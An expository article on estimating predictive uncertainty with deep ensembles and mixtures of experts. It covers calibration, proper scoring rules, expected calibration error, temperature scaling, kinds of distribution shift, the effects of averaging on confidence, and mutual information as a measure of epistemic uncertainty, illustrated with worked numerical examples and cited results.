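# Ensembles and mixtures of experts: estimating predictive uncertainty and modelling distinct regimes

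## Predictive uncertainty, calibration and distribution shift

Predictive uncertainty is the uncertainty in a model's prediction for one particular case. A forecast of rain may be based on strong evidence or almost none, and a builder deciding whether to pour concrete needs to know which. Machine learning fits models to past examples, and two established ways of estimating their predictive uncertainty use several models instead of one. An ensemble averages the predictions of models that all learned the same task. A mixture of experts weights its models differently for different inputs, so that each model can specialise. The concepts needed to judge both methods also apply to a single model, where they are easier to understand.

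### Predictive distributions

A predictive distribution is the set of probabilities a model assigns to the possible outcomes for a given input. For a classifier, which sorts inputs into a fixed number of classes, it is a list of numbers that add up to 1: cat 0.7, dog 0.2, fox 0.1. A neural network produces the list in two steps. It computes one unbounded score per class, the logit $z_k$, and then the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

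$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The largest of these probabilities is the model's confidence.

A regression model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature, so its predictive distribution is a curve over a continuous range. Most regression networks minimise squared error and output a single number, with no estimate of its uncertainty. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell, 2016) adds a second output, so that the network predicts both the mean $\mu(x)$ and the variance $\sigma^2(x)$ of a Gaussian curve. The network can then distinguish "20 degrees, give or take 1" from "20 degrees, give or take 5".

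### Noise and ignorance

*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true relation. The paper illustrates the difference by asking whether a tossed coin will land on heads or tails and whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. Someone who speaks no Swahili would give each answer a 50% probability in both cases. They could find the word's meaning in a dictionary, but they could not look up the result of the toss in advance.

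A single predictive distribution does not distinguish randomness in the outcome from lack of knowledge about its probability. Hüllermeier and Waegeman compare a coin known to be fair with one whose bias could be anything, with every value equally likely. Averaged over the possible biases, the second coin's probability of heads is also exactly one half, even though its bias is unknown. One reason to keep several models is that the spread of their predictions contains information that their average loses. Researchers have formulas for splitting total uncertainty into a part due to randomness and a part due to lack of knowledge.

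Whether uncertainty counts as noise or ignorance depends on the setting. Two illnesses that cause the same temperature may be easy to tell apart once a doctor adds a blood test, and what had been noise disappears. Hüllermeier and Waegeman note that ignorance tends to grow in exchange, because a model with more inputs needs more data to fit. Researchers also disagree about what counts as a large amount of ignorance. *Position* (2025), an essay on uncertainty in language-model agents, describes a case in which only two candidate models remain and they contradict each other. Ignorance is then at its maximum if measured by disagreement, but close to its minimum if measured by the number of candidates left.

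### Calibration

Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. In the example that Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, use, a classifier makes 100 predictions, each with confidence 0.8, and 80 of them should be correct. Perfect calibration means that this holds at every level of confidence $p$:

$$P(\hat{Y} = Y \mid \hat{P} = p) = p$$

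Here $\hat{Y}$ is the predicted class, $Y$ the true class and $\hat{P}$ the confidence. For a regression model, the corresponding check is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside their predicted intervals. For 90% prediction intervals, coverage should be 90%.

A calibrated forecast can still be useless. Suppose it rains on 3 days out of 10, and a forecaster announces a 30% chance of rain every day. Her forecasts are perfectly calibrated, because it rains on 30% of the days with a 30% forecast, but they don't help anyone decide when to carry an umbrella.

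Gneiting, Balabdaoui and Raftery (2007), in *Probabilistic forecasts, calibration and sharpness*, simulated the regression version of this. In each of 10,000 rounds, they drew a mean from a standard normal distribution, then drew the outcome from a normal distribution with that mean and variance 1. One forecaster saw the mean each time, while the other never saw it and always issued the long-run distribution of outcomes. Their 90% intervals had almost the same coverage, 90.0% and 90.7% respectively, but the informed forecaster's intervals had an average width of 3.29, compared with 4.65 for the other's. Gneiting and colleagues call the concentration of the predictive distribution sharpness, and they recommend making forecasts as sharp as possible subject to calibration. Calibration comes first because it is easy to produce narrow intervals that miss the outcome too often.

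### Proper scoring rules

A scoring rule assigns a number to a predictive distribution and the outcome that followed. *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) defines a rule as proper if a forecaster gets her best expected score by reporting what she believes, and strictly proper if any other report gives a worse expected score. Some natural-looking rules are not proper. Suppose the score is the probability given to the outcome that occurred, with higher scores being better, and the forecaster believes there is a 70% chance of rain. Reporting 70% gives her an expected score of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58, while reporting certain rain gives 0.70, so she gains by exaggerating.

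Two strictly proper rules dominate in machine learning, and for both of them lower is better. The negative log-likelihood is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome $y$:

$$\text{NLL} = -\log p(y \mid x)$$

The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the result, where $t_k$ is 1 for the class that occurred and 0 for the others:

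$$\text{BS} = \sum_k (p_k - t_k)^2$$

With the same belief in a 70% chance of rain, reporting 0.7 now gives an average penalty of 0.42, and reporting certainty gives 0.60. *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950) applies the score to ten actual rain forecasts at the US Weather Bureau. They scored 0.19, while a constant forecast at the base rate of 0.3 would have scored 0.42. Ten cases are too few to reveal much about the forecasters' skill, but they show that the score can separate an informative forecast from a merely calibrated one. Brier's version runs from 0 to 2. Many later papers, including Lakshminarayanan and colleagues', divide by the number of classes, so figures from different papers may need converting.

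For a Gaussian prediction the negative log-likelihood becomes, up to a constant,

$$\frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y - \mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)}$$

The first term grows with the predicted variance, and the second grows when the error is large relative to that variance. If a prediction misses by 2 degrees, the loss is 2.0 with a predicted standard deviation of 1, about 1.2 with 2, and about 1.5 with 4. Training on this loss therefore pushes the predicted standard deviation towards the typical size of the errors.

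The negative log-likelihood and the Brier score treat rare events differently. If an event occurs to which the model gave a probability of 0.01, the negative log-likelihood is 4.6. It would be 6.9 at a probability of 0.001 and infinite at zero, so a few confident mistakes can dominate an average. The Brier score is 1.96 at 0.01 and just under 2.00 at 0.001, which is almost no difference, even though the two probabilities mean very different things in a flood warning.

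Both rules also combine several quantities into one number. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard decomposition of the Brier score as the uncertainty of the outcomes, minus resolution (how far the forecasts depart informatively from the base rate), plus reliability (the miscalibration). The constant rain forecast has zero resolution and zero miscalibration, so its score of 0.42 comes entirely from the uncertainty of the outcomes. The total does not show how much each part contributes. It also depends on how predictable the cases are, so a model's score can get worse on new data just because the new data are noisier. For this reason, Gneiting and Raftery warn against comparing scores from different sets of cases.

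### Expected calibration error

Expected calibration error, or ECE, tries to isolate the miscalibration. One sorts the predictions into $B$ bins by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the $n$ predictions:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(b) - \text{conf}(b)\bigr|$$

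Here is an invented case with 20 predictions.

| Confidence bin | Predictions | Average confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4–0.6 | 4 | 0.55 | 3 | 0.75 | 0.20 | 0.040 |
| 0.6–0.8 | 6 | 0.70 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.060 |
| 0.8–1.0 | 10 | 0.95 | 8 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.175. Merging the two lower bins reduces it to 0.095 without changing any prediction. The merged bin holds ten predictions with an average confidence of 0.64 and an accuracy of 0.60, so its gap is 0.04. The lowest bin was underconfident and the middle one overconfident, and these errors offset each other in the merged bin.

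Using more bins does not solve this, because each bin then holds fewer cases and its measured accuracy varies more by chance. Since ECE averages absolute gaps, this chance variation appears as miscalibration. This helps explain a defect that *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (2025) lists, which is that the measured ECE of a model with fixed calibration falls as the test set grows. The usual version of ECE also uses only the top class's probability and ignores how the model distributes the rest. And because ECE is not a proper scoring rule, a forecaster who always predicts the base rate gets a perfect score of zero. A difference of a point or two in ECE on a small test set is weak evidence, and even a large difference needs to be reported with accuracy or a proper score.

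### Temperature scaling

Temperature scaling, the most popular fix for a miscalibrated classifier, leaves the network unchanged and divides every logit by one positive number $T$, the temperature, before the softmax. For example, logits of 3, 1 and 0 give probabilities of 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04 without scaling. With $T = 2$, the probabilities become 0.63, 0.23 and 0.14. Accuracy stays the same because scaling doesn't change the order of the classes.

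To choose $T$, one minimises the negative log-likelihood on labelled examples held out from training. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that this is easy because the loss is convex in $1/T$ and has a single minimum as long as the classifier gets at least one held-out example wrong. At that minimum, the average loss equals the loss expected under the model's own probabilities. If the classifier makes no errors on the held-out set, the best temperature is zero and every prediction becomes certain. With a small set this can happen by luck, and the procedure then makes overconfidence worse. Mattei and Loureiro suggest forbidding any adjustment that raises confidence.

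Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling famous by showing how much it could reduce calibration error. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small images in 100 classes, it reduced the ECE of a 110-layer network from 16.53% to 1.26%. A more flexible method, which fitted a whole matrix of parameters to the same held-out images, overfitted and gave an ECE of 25.49%. They argue that networks become overconfident because a large network soon classifies nearly all its training examples correctly and can then lower its training loss further only by raising its confidence. These results are for networks from 2017, and the size of the problem has changed since. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, found that image classifiers were consistently better calibrated when they started from large pretrained models than when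 they were trained from scratch.

Temperature scaling applies the same correction to every input, so a noisy input and an unfamiliar one with similar logits receive similar confidence. It also assumes that the held-out examples resemble the inputs the model will later receive. Ovadia and colleagues found that calibration on held-out data did not reliably hold when the input distribution changed.

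### Kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. The term covers several situations that need different remedies. Here $p(x)$ denotes how often each input occurs, $p(y)$ how often each class occurs, and $p(y \mid x)$ the relation between input and outcome.

In covariate shift, $p(x)$ changes while $p(y \mid x)$ stays the same. For example, when a hospital buys a new scanner, the images look different, but the same tissue still means the same disease. The model may have been trained on few or no examples of the inputs it now receives. Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, gives an extreme example. Inputs are either 0 or 1, and every training example has input 0, where the label is a coin flip. At input 1, the label equals a hidden bit. More examples at 0 reveal nothing about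 that bit, but a single example at 1 reveals it. This shows that defining epistemic uncertainty as the part that more data would remove, as textbooks often do, is incomplete until one says where the data come from.

A change in class frequencies alters $p(y)$ but not how each class looks, and it can have a large effect on the correct probabilities. Suppose a model trained on X-rays, half of which show a disease, correctly gives one image a probability of 0.8, or odds of 4 to 1. In a screening programme where only one person in ten is ill, the correct odds for the same image are 4 to 9, a probability of about 0.31. If the new frequencies are known, this correction needs only simple arithmetic and no retraining.

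The relation $p(y \mid x)$ can itself change. For example, borrowers with the same income and debts default more often in a recession. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give the example of a coin that someone replaces with another between tosses. If the distribution of inputs stays the same, an ensemble cannot detect the change from the inputs alone, however many models it combines. Detecting it requires new outcomes or an extra input that indicates the current conditions.

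Finally, an input may belong to no known class, such as when a classifier of handwritten digits receives a letter. The softmax probabilities over the ten digits still sum to 1, so the classifier predicts a digit anyway. No label is correct, so accuracy, ECE and both scoring rules are undefined. Ovadia and colleagues instead check whether the model spreads its probability widely on such inputs, as one would want.

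Real shifts mix these kinds. In the chest X-ray data that Roschewitz and colleagues used, the scanner, the patient population and the share of diseased patients all changed at once.

### Two ways of combining models

Each member of an ensemble learns the whole task. The ensemble averages the predictive distributions of its $M$ members, with equal weights for every input, to give $p(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m p_m(y \mid x)$. In a mixture of experts, each expert may learn only part of the task, and a gate computes the weights from the input, giving $p(y \mid x) = \sum_k g_k(x)\,p_k(y \mid x)$. Averaging addresses uncertainty about which of several plausible models is right, while gating addresses cases where different inputs follow different relations. Gating works only as well as the gate can distinguish those inputs.

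## Averaging separately trained models

The most common way to build an ensemble of neural networks is to train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the predictions. Researchers had done this since the 1990s to reduce errors. In 2016 Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed it as a way to estimate uncertainty, calling it a deep ensemble. The leading alternative at the time was the Bayesian neural network, which learns a probability distribution over its weights and is usually slower and harder to train.

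### The recipe

1. Choose a network that outputs a full predictive distribution: softmax probabilities for a classifier, a mean and a variance for a regression network. The variance has to be positive, so the raw output $z$ passes through the function $\log(1 + e^z)$, and a small constant such as $10^{-6}$ keeps it away from zero.
2. Train on a proper scoring rule. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues used the negative log-likelihood for both kinds of network.
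3. Give each network its own random starting weights and its own random order of training examples. Every network sees the whole training set. The default number of networks, $M$, is five.
4. Average the $M$ predictive distributions with equal weights.

The original method also had an optional step called adversarial training. Each model also trains on a copy of every example, with the input changed slightly in the way that most increases the loss, so that predictions vary smoothly around the data. This made little difference on the regression benchmarks, and on a dataset of house-number photographs its benefit shrank as the ensemble grew. It is no longer common practice. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (Fredsgaard and Schmidt, 2025) describes the usual ensemble as one whose members differ only in their starting weights and the order of their training examples.

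Because the networks never interact, they can train at the same time on separate machines. Training and prediction each take about $M$ times as much computation as for one network. Researchers have developed versions that need less computation. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* (2022) objects that a single larger network might do as well.

Since only the members' average matters, they could instead be trained together on the loss of their averaged probabilities. *Why M Heads are Better than One* (Lee, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2015) tests this approach. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in 10 classes, four separately trained networks reached an accuracy of 80.72%. Four jointly trained networks reached 77.10%, about the same as the 77.06% of a single network. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, five jointly trained networks reached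 49.81%, compared with 56.79% for one network. Lee and colleagues attribute these poor results to a lack of diversity among the jointly trained networks.

### Why every member sees all the data

In many older ensembles, each member was trained on a different bootstrap sample of the training data. A bootstrap sample consists of $N$ examples drawn at random with replacement from a training set of $N$, so some examples can appear several times. The chance that a particular example is never drawn is $(1 - 1/N)^N$, which approaches $1/e$, or about 37%, for large $N$. Each member is then trained on about 63% of the distinct examples.

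For some models, resampling is worth the loss of training data. A linear regression always reaches the same solution when trained on the same data, so without resampling all the members would be identical. Neural networks already reach different solutions when they start from different weights, and they tend to need a lot of data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that bootstrap sampling made their neural network ensembles worse, so they stopped using it.

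Lee and colleagues found the same on CIFAR-10, where training on bootstrap samples reduced the ensemble's accuracy from 80.72% to 78.40%. With one type of network on ImageNet, the bootstrap ensemble reached 55.02%, below the 58.90% of a single network trained on all the data. To test whether the missing examples or the duplicates caused the drop, they repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment with 31,500 distinct images, about 63% of the full set, and no duplicates. Accuracy fell by a similar amount, which suggests that the missing examples were the cause.

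The missing data is probably only part of the explanation. It may explain why the individual networks get worse, but resampling also seems to add little useful variety. Nixon, Lakshminarayanan and Tran (2020), in *Why Are Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles Not Better?*, adjusted for the share of distinct examples and still found no benefit from the bootstrap over simpler methods. *On Uniform, Bayesian, and PAC-Bayesian Deep Ensembles* (2024) reports that bootstrap samples made the ensembles worse in every experiment that used them.

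Without the bootstrap, an ensemble's uncertainty estimate leaves out the effect of the training sample. A different training set would have produced different predictions, and resampling imitates that variation. *Confident Neural Network Regression with Bootstrapped Deep Ensembles* (2022) points out that members trained on identical data differ only because of the randomness of training. They can all make the same prediction even when another sample of data would have changed it.

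### The mean and variance of the combined prediction

For a classifier, averaging the predictive distributions just means averaging the probabilities class by class. For regression, the average of $M$ Gaussian curves is a mixture, which can have several humps. Its mean is the average of the members' means:

$$\mu_*(x) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m(x)$$

Its variance follows from the rule that a variance is the expected square minus the square of the mean. Under member $m$ the expected square of the outcome is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging this over the members and subtracting $\mu_*^2$ gives

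$$\sigma_*^2(x) = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2(x)}_{\text{average noise}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \bigl(\mu_m(x) - \mu_*(x)\bigr)^2}_{\text{spread of the means}}$$

The first term is the average noise the members predict, and the second is how much their predicted means differ. Many researchers interpret the second term as a measure of ignorance, though that interpretation may not be justified.

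Suppose three members predict means of 2, 3 and 7, each with variance 1. The combined mean is 4. The members' distances from it are 2, 1 and 3, so the spread is (4 + 1 + 9)/3 = 4.67. Adding the average noise of 1 gives a total variance of 5.67, or a standard deviation of about 2.4, compared with 1 for each member alone.

To make intervals easy to compute, Lakshminarayanan and colleagues replace the mixture with a single Gaussian that has the same mean and variance. This is harmless when the members roughly agree, but in the example it changes the prediction considerably. The mixture has one peak near 2.5 and another at 7, with little probability between them, while the Gaussian's density at 5 is about four times the mixture's.

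### The original experiments

Lakshminarayanan and colleagues first compared the uncertainty bands of several methods on a toy problem, using 20 points drawn from the curve $y = x^3$ with added noise of standard deviation 3. One method, a common shortcut at the time, trained five networks on squared error and used the spread of their predictions as the variance. Networks that learned the variance gave better bands, and combining five of them helped further, particularly away from the training points. This is a visual result on one small problem, so it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

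They then ran tests on ten standard regression datasets, using small networks with one hidden layer. The main competing method was Monte Carlo dropout, which runs one network several times with random parts switched off and averages the results. The table shows the negative log-likelihood on five of the datasets, where lower is better.

| Dataset | Five networks, spread only | One network, learned variance | Five networks, learned variance | Monte Carlo dropout |
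|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 | 2.46 |
| Concrete | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 | 3.04 |
| Energy | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 | 1.99 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 | 2.80 |
| Protein | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 | 2.89 |

Estimating uncertainty only from how much the networks' mean predictions differ fails because networks can agree closely about the mean of a very noisy outcome. On a dataset of songs and their release years, 80% intervals computed this way contained only 20% of the outcomes. Most of the improvement over this shortcut comes from learning the variance, which a single network can do. Going from one network to five helps much less.

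The advantage over dropout was clear on some datasets and within the margin of error on others, such as Boston housing and concrete. The dropout figures came from an earlier paper. The deep ensembles sometimes had a higher root mean squared error than dropout, as on the energy data (2.09 against 1.66). Lakshminarayanan and colleagues believe this is because they trained their networks to maximise likelihood, while root mean squared error depends only on the predicted mean.

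For classification, the largest test was on ImageNet:

| Members | Error rate | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 0.959 | 0.317 |
| 2 | 20.5% | 0.867 | 0.294 |
| 5 | 19.1% | 0.809 | 0.280 |
| 10 | 18.7% | 0.789 | 0.275 |

The Brier scores here are on the scale that runs from 0 to 2.

They also trained networks on handwritten digits and showed them letters. As the ensemble grew, its probabilities for the letters spread out over more digits, as they should, while dropout still gave almost all the probability to a single digit for some letters. Networks trained only on photographs of dogs gave a similar result when shown photographs of other things.

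These experiments made deep ensembles the standard baseline for other methods. They are weak evidence about current models, because the networks were small or are now old, and the competing methods were those available in 2016.

### Why averaging helps

The gain from averaging has a simple explanation, and for the Brier score it is exact. Take one class $k$. Let $p_{mk}$ be member $m$'s probability for it, $\bar p_k$ the average over the members, and $t_k$ the outcome, 1 or 0 as before. Split each member's error into two parts:

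$$p_{mk} - t_k = (p_{mk} - \bar p_k) + (\bar p_k - t_k)$$

Now square both sides and average over the members. The cross term is $2(\bar p_k - t_k)$ times the average of $p_{mk} - \bar p_k$, and that average is zero because deviations from a mean cancel. Two squares remain. Summing over the classes and rearranging gives

$$\text{BS}(\bar p) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \text{BS}(p_m) \;-\; \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k (p_{mk} - \bar p_k)^2$$

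The Brier score of the averaged prediction equals the members' average Brier score minus the variance of their predictions. Since a variance cannot be negative, the averaged prediction never scores worse than the members do on average, and it scores strictly better whenever they disagree. The variance does not depend on the outcome, so the size of the gain is known before the outcome is. The same algebra applies to the squared error of a predicted mean.

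This also explains why five members are usually enough. If the members come from independent runs of the same random training procedure, an ensemble of $M$ members has an expected score of $B_\infty + V/M$, where $B_\infty$ is the score of an infinitely large ensemble and $V$ is the variance between training runs. Five members therefore give 80% of the possible gain, and ten give 90%. In the ImageNet figures, the scores for one and two members imply $V = 0.046$ and $B_\infty = 0.271$, which predicts 0.280 for five members and 0.276 for ten. The measured scores were 0.280 and 0.275.

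*A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (Krüger, 2024) extends the identity to the kernel scores, a family of scoring rules that includes common scores for continuous outcomes. The negative log-likelihood is not in the family. The averaged forecast still cannot score worse on it than the members do on average, because the logarithm is concave, but the gain depends on the outcome and is largest when a confident member turns out to be wrong. Suppose two members give rain probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5. The gain in Brier score is 0.08 whether or not it rains, while the gain in negative log-likelihood is 0.04 if it rains and 0.29 if it stays dry.

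### The average and the best member

The average can still do worse than the best member. If it does rain in the example, the member that predicted 0.9 has a Brier score of 0.02, and the average has 0.18. An average of one good model and four poor ones can easily be worse than the good model alone. This is less of a risk for deep ensembles than for most other ensembles, because their members share a design and a training set and tend to be about equally good.

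The identity does not apply to accuracy either. Suppose there are two classes and three members give the correct one probabilities of 0.51, 0.51 and 0.10. Two of the three members are right, but the average of all three is 0.37, so the ensemble picks the wrong class. Averaging is therefore not guaranteed to improve accuracy, although it usually does in practice, as it did on ImageNet.

Even where the average beats every member overall, some member may do better on a particular input. Lee and colleagues found that at least one of their four CIFAR-10 networks was right on 89.89% of inputs, while the average was right on 80.72%. Some of that gap is luck, since four different guesses have more chances to be right than one. A gate that chose well among the networks for each input could in principle recover part of the gap.

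McAfee and Barnes (2025), in *Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?*, compared an unusually large ensemble of 100 networks with each of its members. They trained the networks on climate simulations to predict the state of El Niño, the periodic warming of the tropical Pacific, from 1 to 24 months ahead. Averaged over all lead times, the ensemble beat every one of its members. For forecasts up to about three months ahead, it was still more accurate than the best network, but its negative log-likelihood and Brier score were worse. This deficit disappeared when they trained separate ensembles for individual lead times, so it came partly from training one network to predict 24 months at once. The other cause, the ensemble's underconfidence, remained.

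### Averaging lowers confidence

Rahaman and Thiery (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles*, argue that underconfidence is a general risk of averaging. They measure a prediction's uncertainty by its entropy, $H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, which is zero when one class has all the probability and largest when all classes are equally likely. Entropy is concave, so when an ensemble averages its members' predictions, the result is at least as uncertain as those predictions are on average.

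*Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (Wu and Gales, 2021) shows that an ensemble's confidence in its top class also never exceeds the average confidence of its members. If one member gives two classes probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives them 0.2 and 0.8, their average confidence is 0.85. The ensemble's probabilities are 0.55 and 0.45, so its confidence is 0.55. The ensemble's confidence equals the members' average when they all favour the same class.

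Averaging the models' predictions lowers confidence, which improves calibration if the models are overconfident. If they are already calibrated, lower confidence makes calibration worse, because averaging usually raises accuracy at the same time. Rahaman and Thiery tested both cases on CIFAR-100 by averaging a set of overconfident networks, then calibrating each network with temperature scaling and averaging again.

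| Predictions | Accuracy | ECE | Negative log-likelihood | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overconfident networks, individually | 70.8% | 9.8% | 1.17 | 0.411 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 5.9% | 0.782 | 0.308 |
| Calibrated networks, individually | 70.8% | 2.1% | 1.07 | 0.396 |
| Their average | 78.4% | 13.2% | 0.859 | 0.331 |

Averaging reduced the calibration error of the overconfident networks from 9.8% to 5.9% but raised that of the calibrated networks from 2.1% to 13.2%. Some of this increase was unavoidable. The calibrated networks were right 70.8% of the time, so with a calibration error of 2.1%, their average confidence was at most 72.9%. The ensemble's average confidence could not exceed that, although the ensemble was right 78.4% of the time. Wu and Gales prove more generally that if the members and the ensemble all have an average confidence equal to their accuracy, the ensemble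 cannot be more accurate than its average member.

Calibrating the members first also made the ensemble worse on both proper scores, which the Brier identity explains. Temperature scaling improved the members' average Brier score by 0.015, from 0.411 to 0.396. But it also moved their probabilities closer together, which reduced the variance between them by 0.038, from 0.103 to 0.065. This loss of variance outweighed the improvement in the members.

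The best settings for one network may not be the best for an ensemble. Fredsgaard and Schmidt tested this on four classification tasks, using images, graphs, tables and text. One setting they studied was when to stop training, which people normally decide from each network's own score on held-out data. Tuning for the ensemble's score instead generally matched or improved the results, though the benefit varied a lot between tasks.

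The same thing happens in regression, where the amount of underconfidence can be calculated. Suppose the members are calibrated in the sense that their average predicted variance and average squared error are both 1.0. If the spread of their means averages 0.2, the squared error of the combined mean is 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.8, but the variance formula adds the spread and gives 1.2. Disagreement lowers the squared error and raises the predicted variance by the same amount, so they differ by twice the spread. Krüger shows for kernel scores in general that averaging calibrated forecasts produces underconfidence, by an amount that depends on their disagreement.

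Statisticians knew about both effects before deep ensembles existed. *Forecast combinations* (2022), a review of more than 50 years of research, cites a 2004 study showing that averaging can improve the calibration of overconfident forecasts, and several showing that it can spoil the calibration of good ones. Early results on deep ensembles looked so favourable partly because the networks of the time tended to be overconfident. Some newer training methods produce underconfident networks instead. Rahaman and Thiery found that this is typical of mixup, a popular technique that trains networks on blends of two images, and that averaging these networks makes the underconfidence worse.

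### Shared and independent evidence

More fundamentally, an average can be too cautious because it does not add up evidence. Suppose two calibrated forecasters start from even odds of rain. Each then sees a different piece of evidence, independent of the other given the weather, and arrives at a probability of 0.8. Each piece has multiplied the odds by 4, so someone who had both would have odds of 16 to 1, a probability of 0.94, whereas the average of the two forecasts is still 0.8.

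If both forecasters had seen the same evidence, 0.8 would be the right answer. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) makes the same point with two experts who each report a probability after seeing a coin land on heads. Averaging is sensible if they watched the same flip, but if they watched different flips, the combined probability should be higher than either of theirs. It is impossible to tell from the forecasts alone which case applies.

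*Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (Satopää and Ungar, 2015) proves that a weighted average of differing forecasts is always suboptimal if each forecaster has used some body of information correctly. It recommends extremizing, which means moving the average further from the forecast one would make with no evidence.

The members of a deep ensemble don't fit this description well. They learned from the same data, so five networks that each predict a probability of 0.8 don't provide five independent pieces of evidence. Multiplying their odds would give 1,024 to 1, or a badly overconfident probability of 0.999. The networks differ partly because each has made its own errors in fitting the data, and many are already overconfident. The right adjustment to their average lies somewhere between none and full multiplication of the odds, but it can even be to make the average less extreme.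 It has to be estimated from held-out outcomes, which is why it matters whether one recalibrates before or after averaging.

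## Disagreement between members as a measure of ignorance

Many researchers use the spread of an ensemble's predictions to estimate epistemic uncertainty. If networks trained on the same data make different predictions for an input, the data apparently did not determine the answer for that input. This reasoning is plausible, but it rests on several assumptions, and some of them fail in ways that affect how the estimate should be used.

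### Splitting the entropy

For a classifier, the usual measure starts from the entropy of the average prediction, $H(\bar p)$. With natural logarithms the unit of entropy is the nat, and a 50/50 prediction has an entropy of log 2, or 0.693 nats. This entropy splits exactly into two parts:

$$\underbrace{H(\bar p)}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m H(p_m)}_{\text{average entropy}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m\sum_k p_{mk}\log\frac{p_{mk}}{\bar p_k}}_{\text{mutual information}}$$

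The average entropy is the average uncertainty in the members' individual predictions. The mutual information grows as those predictions move away from their average. The standard reading treats the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information as epistemic. Suppose we pick a member at random and draw an outcome from its prediction. The mutual information is called that because it measures how much, on average, learning which member we picked would reduce our uncertainty about the outcome.

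Here are three ensembles that all give an event a probability of one half on average.

| Members' predictions | Total | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 0.5 | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| Half 0.99, half 0.01 | 0.693 | 0.056 | 0.637 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |

The evenly spread ensemble corresponds to the coin whose bias could be anything. Not knowing the bias contributes 0.193 nats to the uncertainty about that coin's next toss.

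Active-learning systems, which choose examples for people to label next, often pick inputs with high mutual information. Doctors could use the same score to decide which cases to check. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) computes it from five networks to find images that a computer should not triage without review. The paper describes the score as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty, not as a complete separation of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty. It also calibrates each network first, which affects the score by changing how far apart the members' probabilities are.

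*Subjective Risk Decomposition* (Alamri, Caprio and Brown, 2026) derives a split of this form from any strictly proper scoring rule, not only the logarithmic one. With the Brier score, the entropy becomes $1 - \sum_k p_k^2$ and the disagreement becomes the variance of the members' probabilities. The derivation also includes a term for the discrepancy between the model and reality, which nobody can compute without knowing the true probabilities. Average entropy and disagreement depend only on the model's predictions, so they are easy to compute for a new input with no label but cannot reveal an error that all the members share.

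### The usual argument

The case for treating disagreement as epistemic uncertainty has three premises:

1. The members of an ensemble resemble draws from a Bayesian posterior, the probability distribution over possible models that results from combining prior beliefs with the training data.
2. The spread of such draws measures epistemic uncertainty.
3. Epistemic uncertainty is the part that more data would remove.

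Each premise is only partly right, so strong disagreement between members on an input does not necessarily mean that the model needs more data.

### More data of which kind

In Young's two-region example, every training example has input 0 and a coin-flip label, while the label at input 1 equals a hidden bit. Someone who knew the bit would know the label at input 1, so none of the uncertainty there is aleatoric. The mutual information between the bit and that label remains the full 0.693 nats however many examples arrive at input 0. All of this uncertainty is therefore epistemic by the standard measure, but none of it is epistemic if the term is defined as uncertainty that more training data removes. Young proves from this case that no classification of uncertainty can satisfy both the measure and the definition.

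Suppose instead that the label at input 1 matches the hidden bit only 90% of the time. The total uncertainty is still 0.693 nats, of which 0.325 are noise and 0.368 are epistemic. On average, one label from input 1 reduces the epistemic part to 0.146, and a second reduces it to 0.083. Even a million labels from input 0 would leave it at 0.368.

Real training data rarely leave out a region entirely, and with any overlap the epistemic part eventually shrinks to zero, but this may take far more data than anyone has. If one training example in 10,000 comes from input 1, a dataset of 1,000 examples has a 90% chance of containing none, and the expected epistemic uncertainty falls only from 0.368 to 0.347. Young shows more generally that a dataset of $n$ examples reduces this uncertainty very little unless the region's share of the data is at least about $1/n$.

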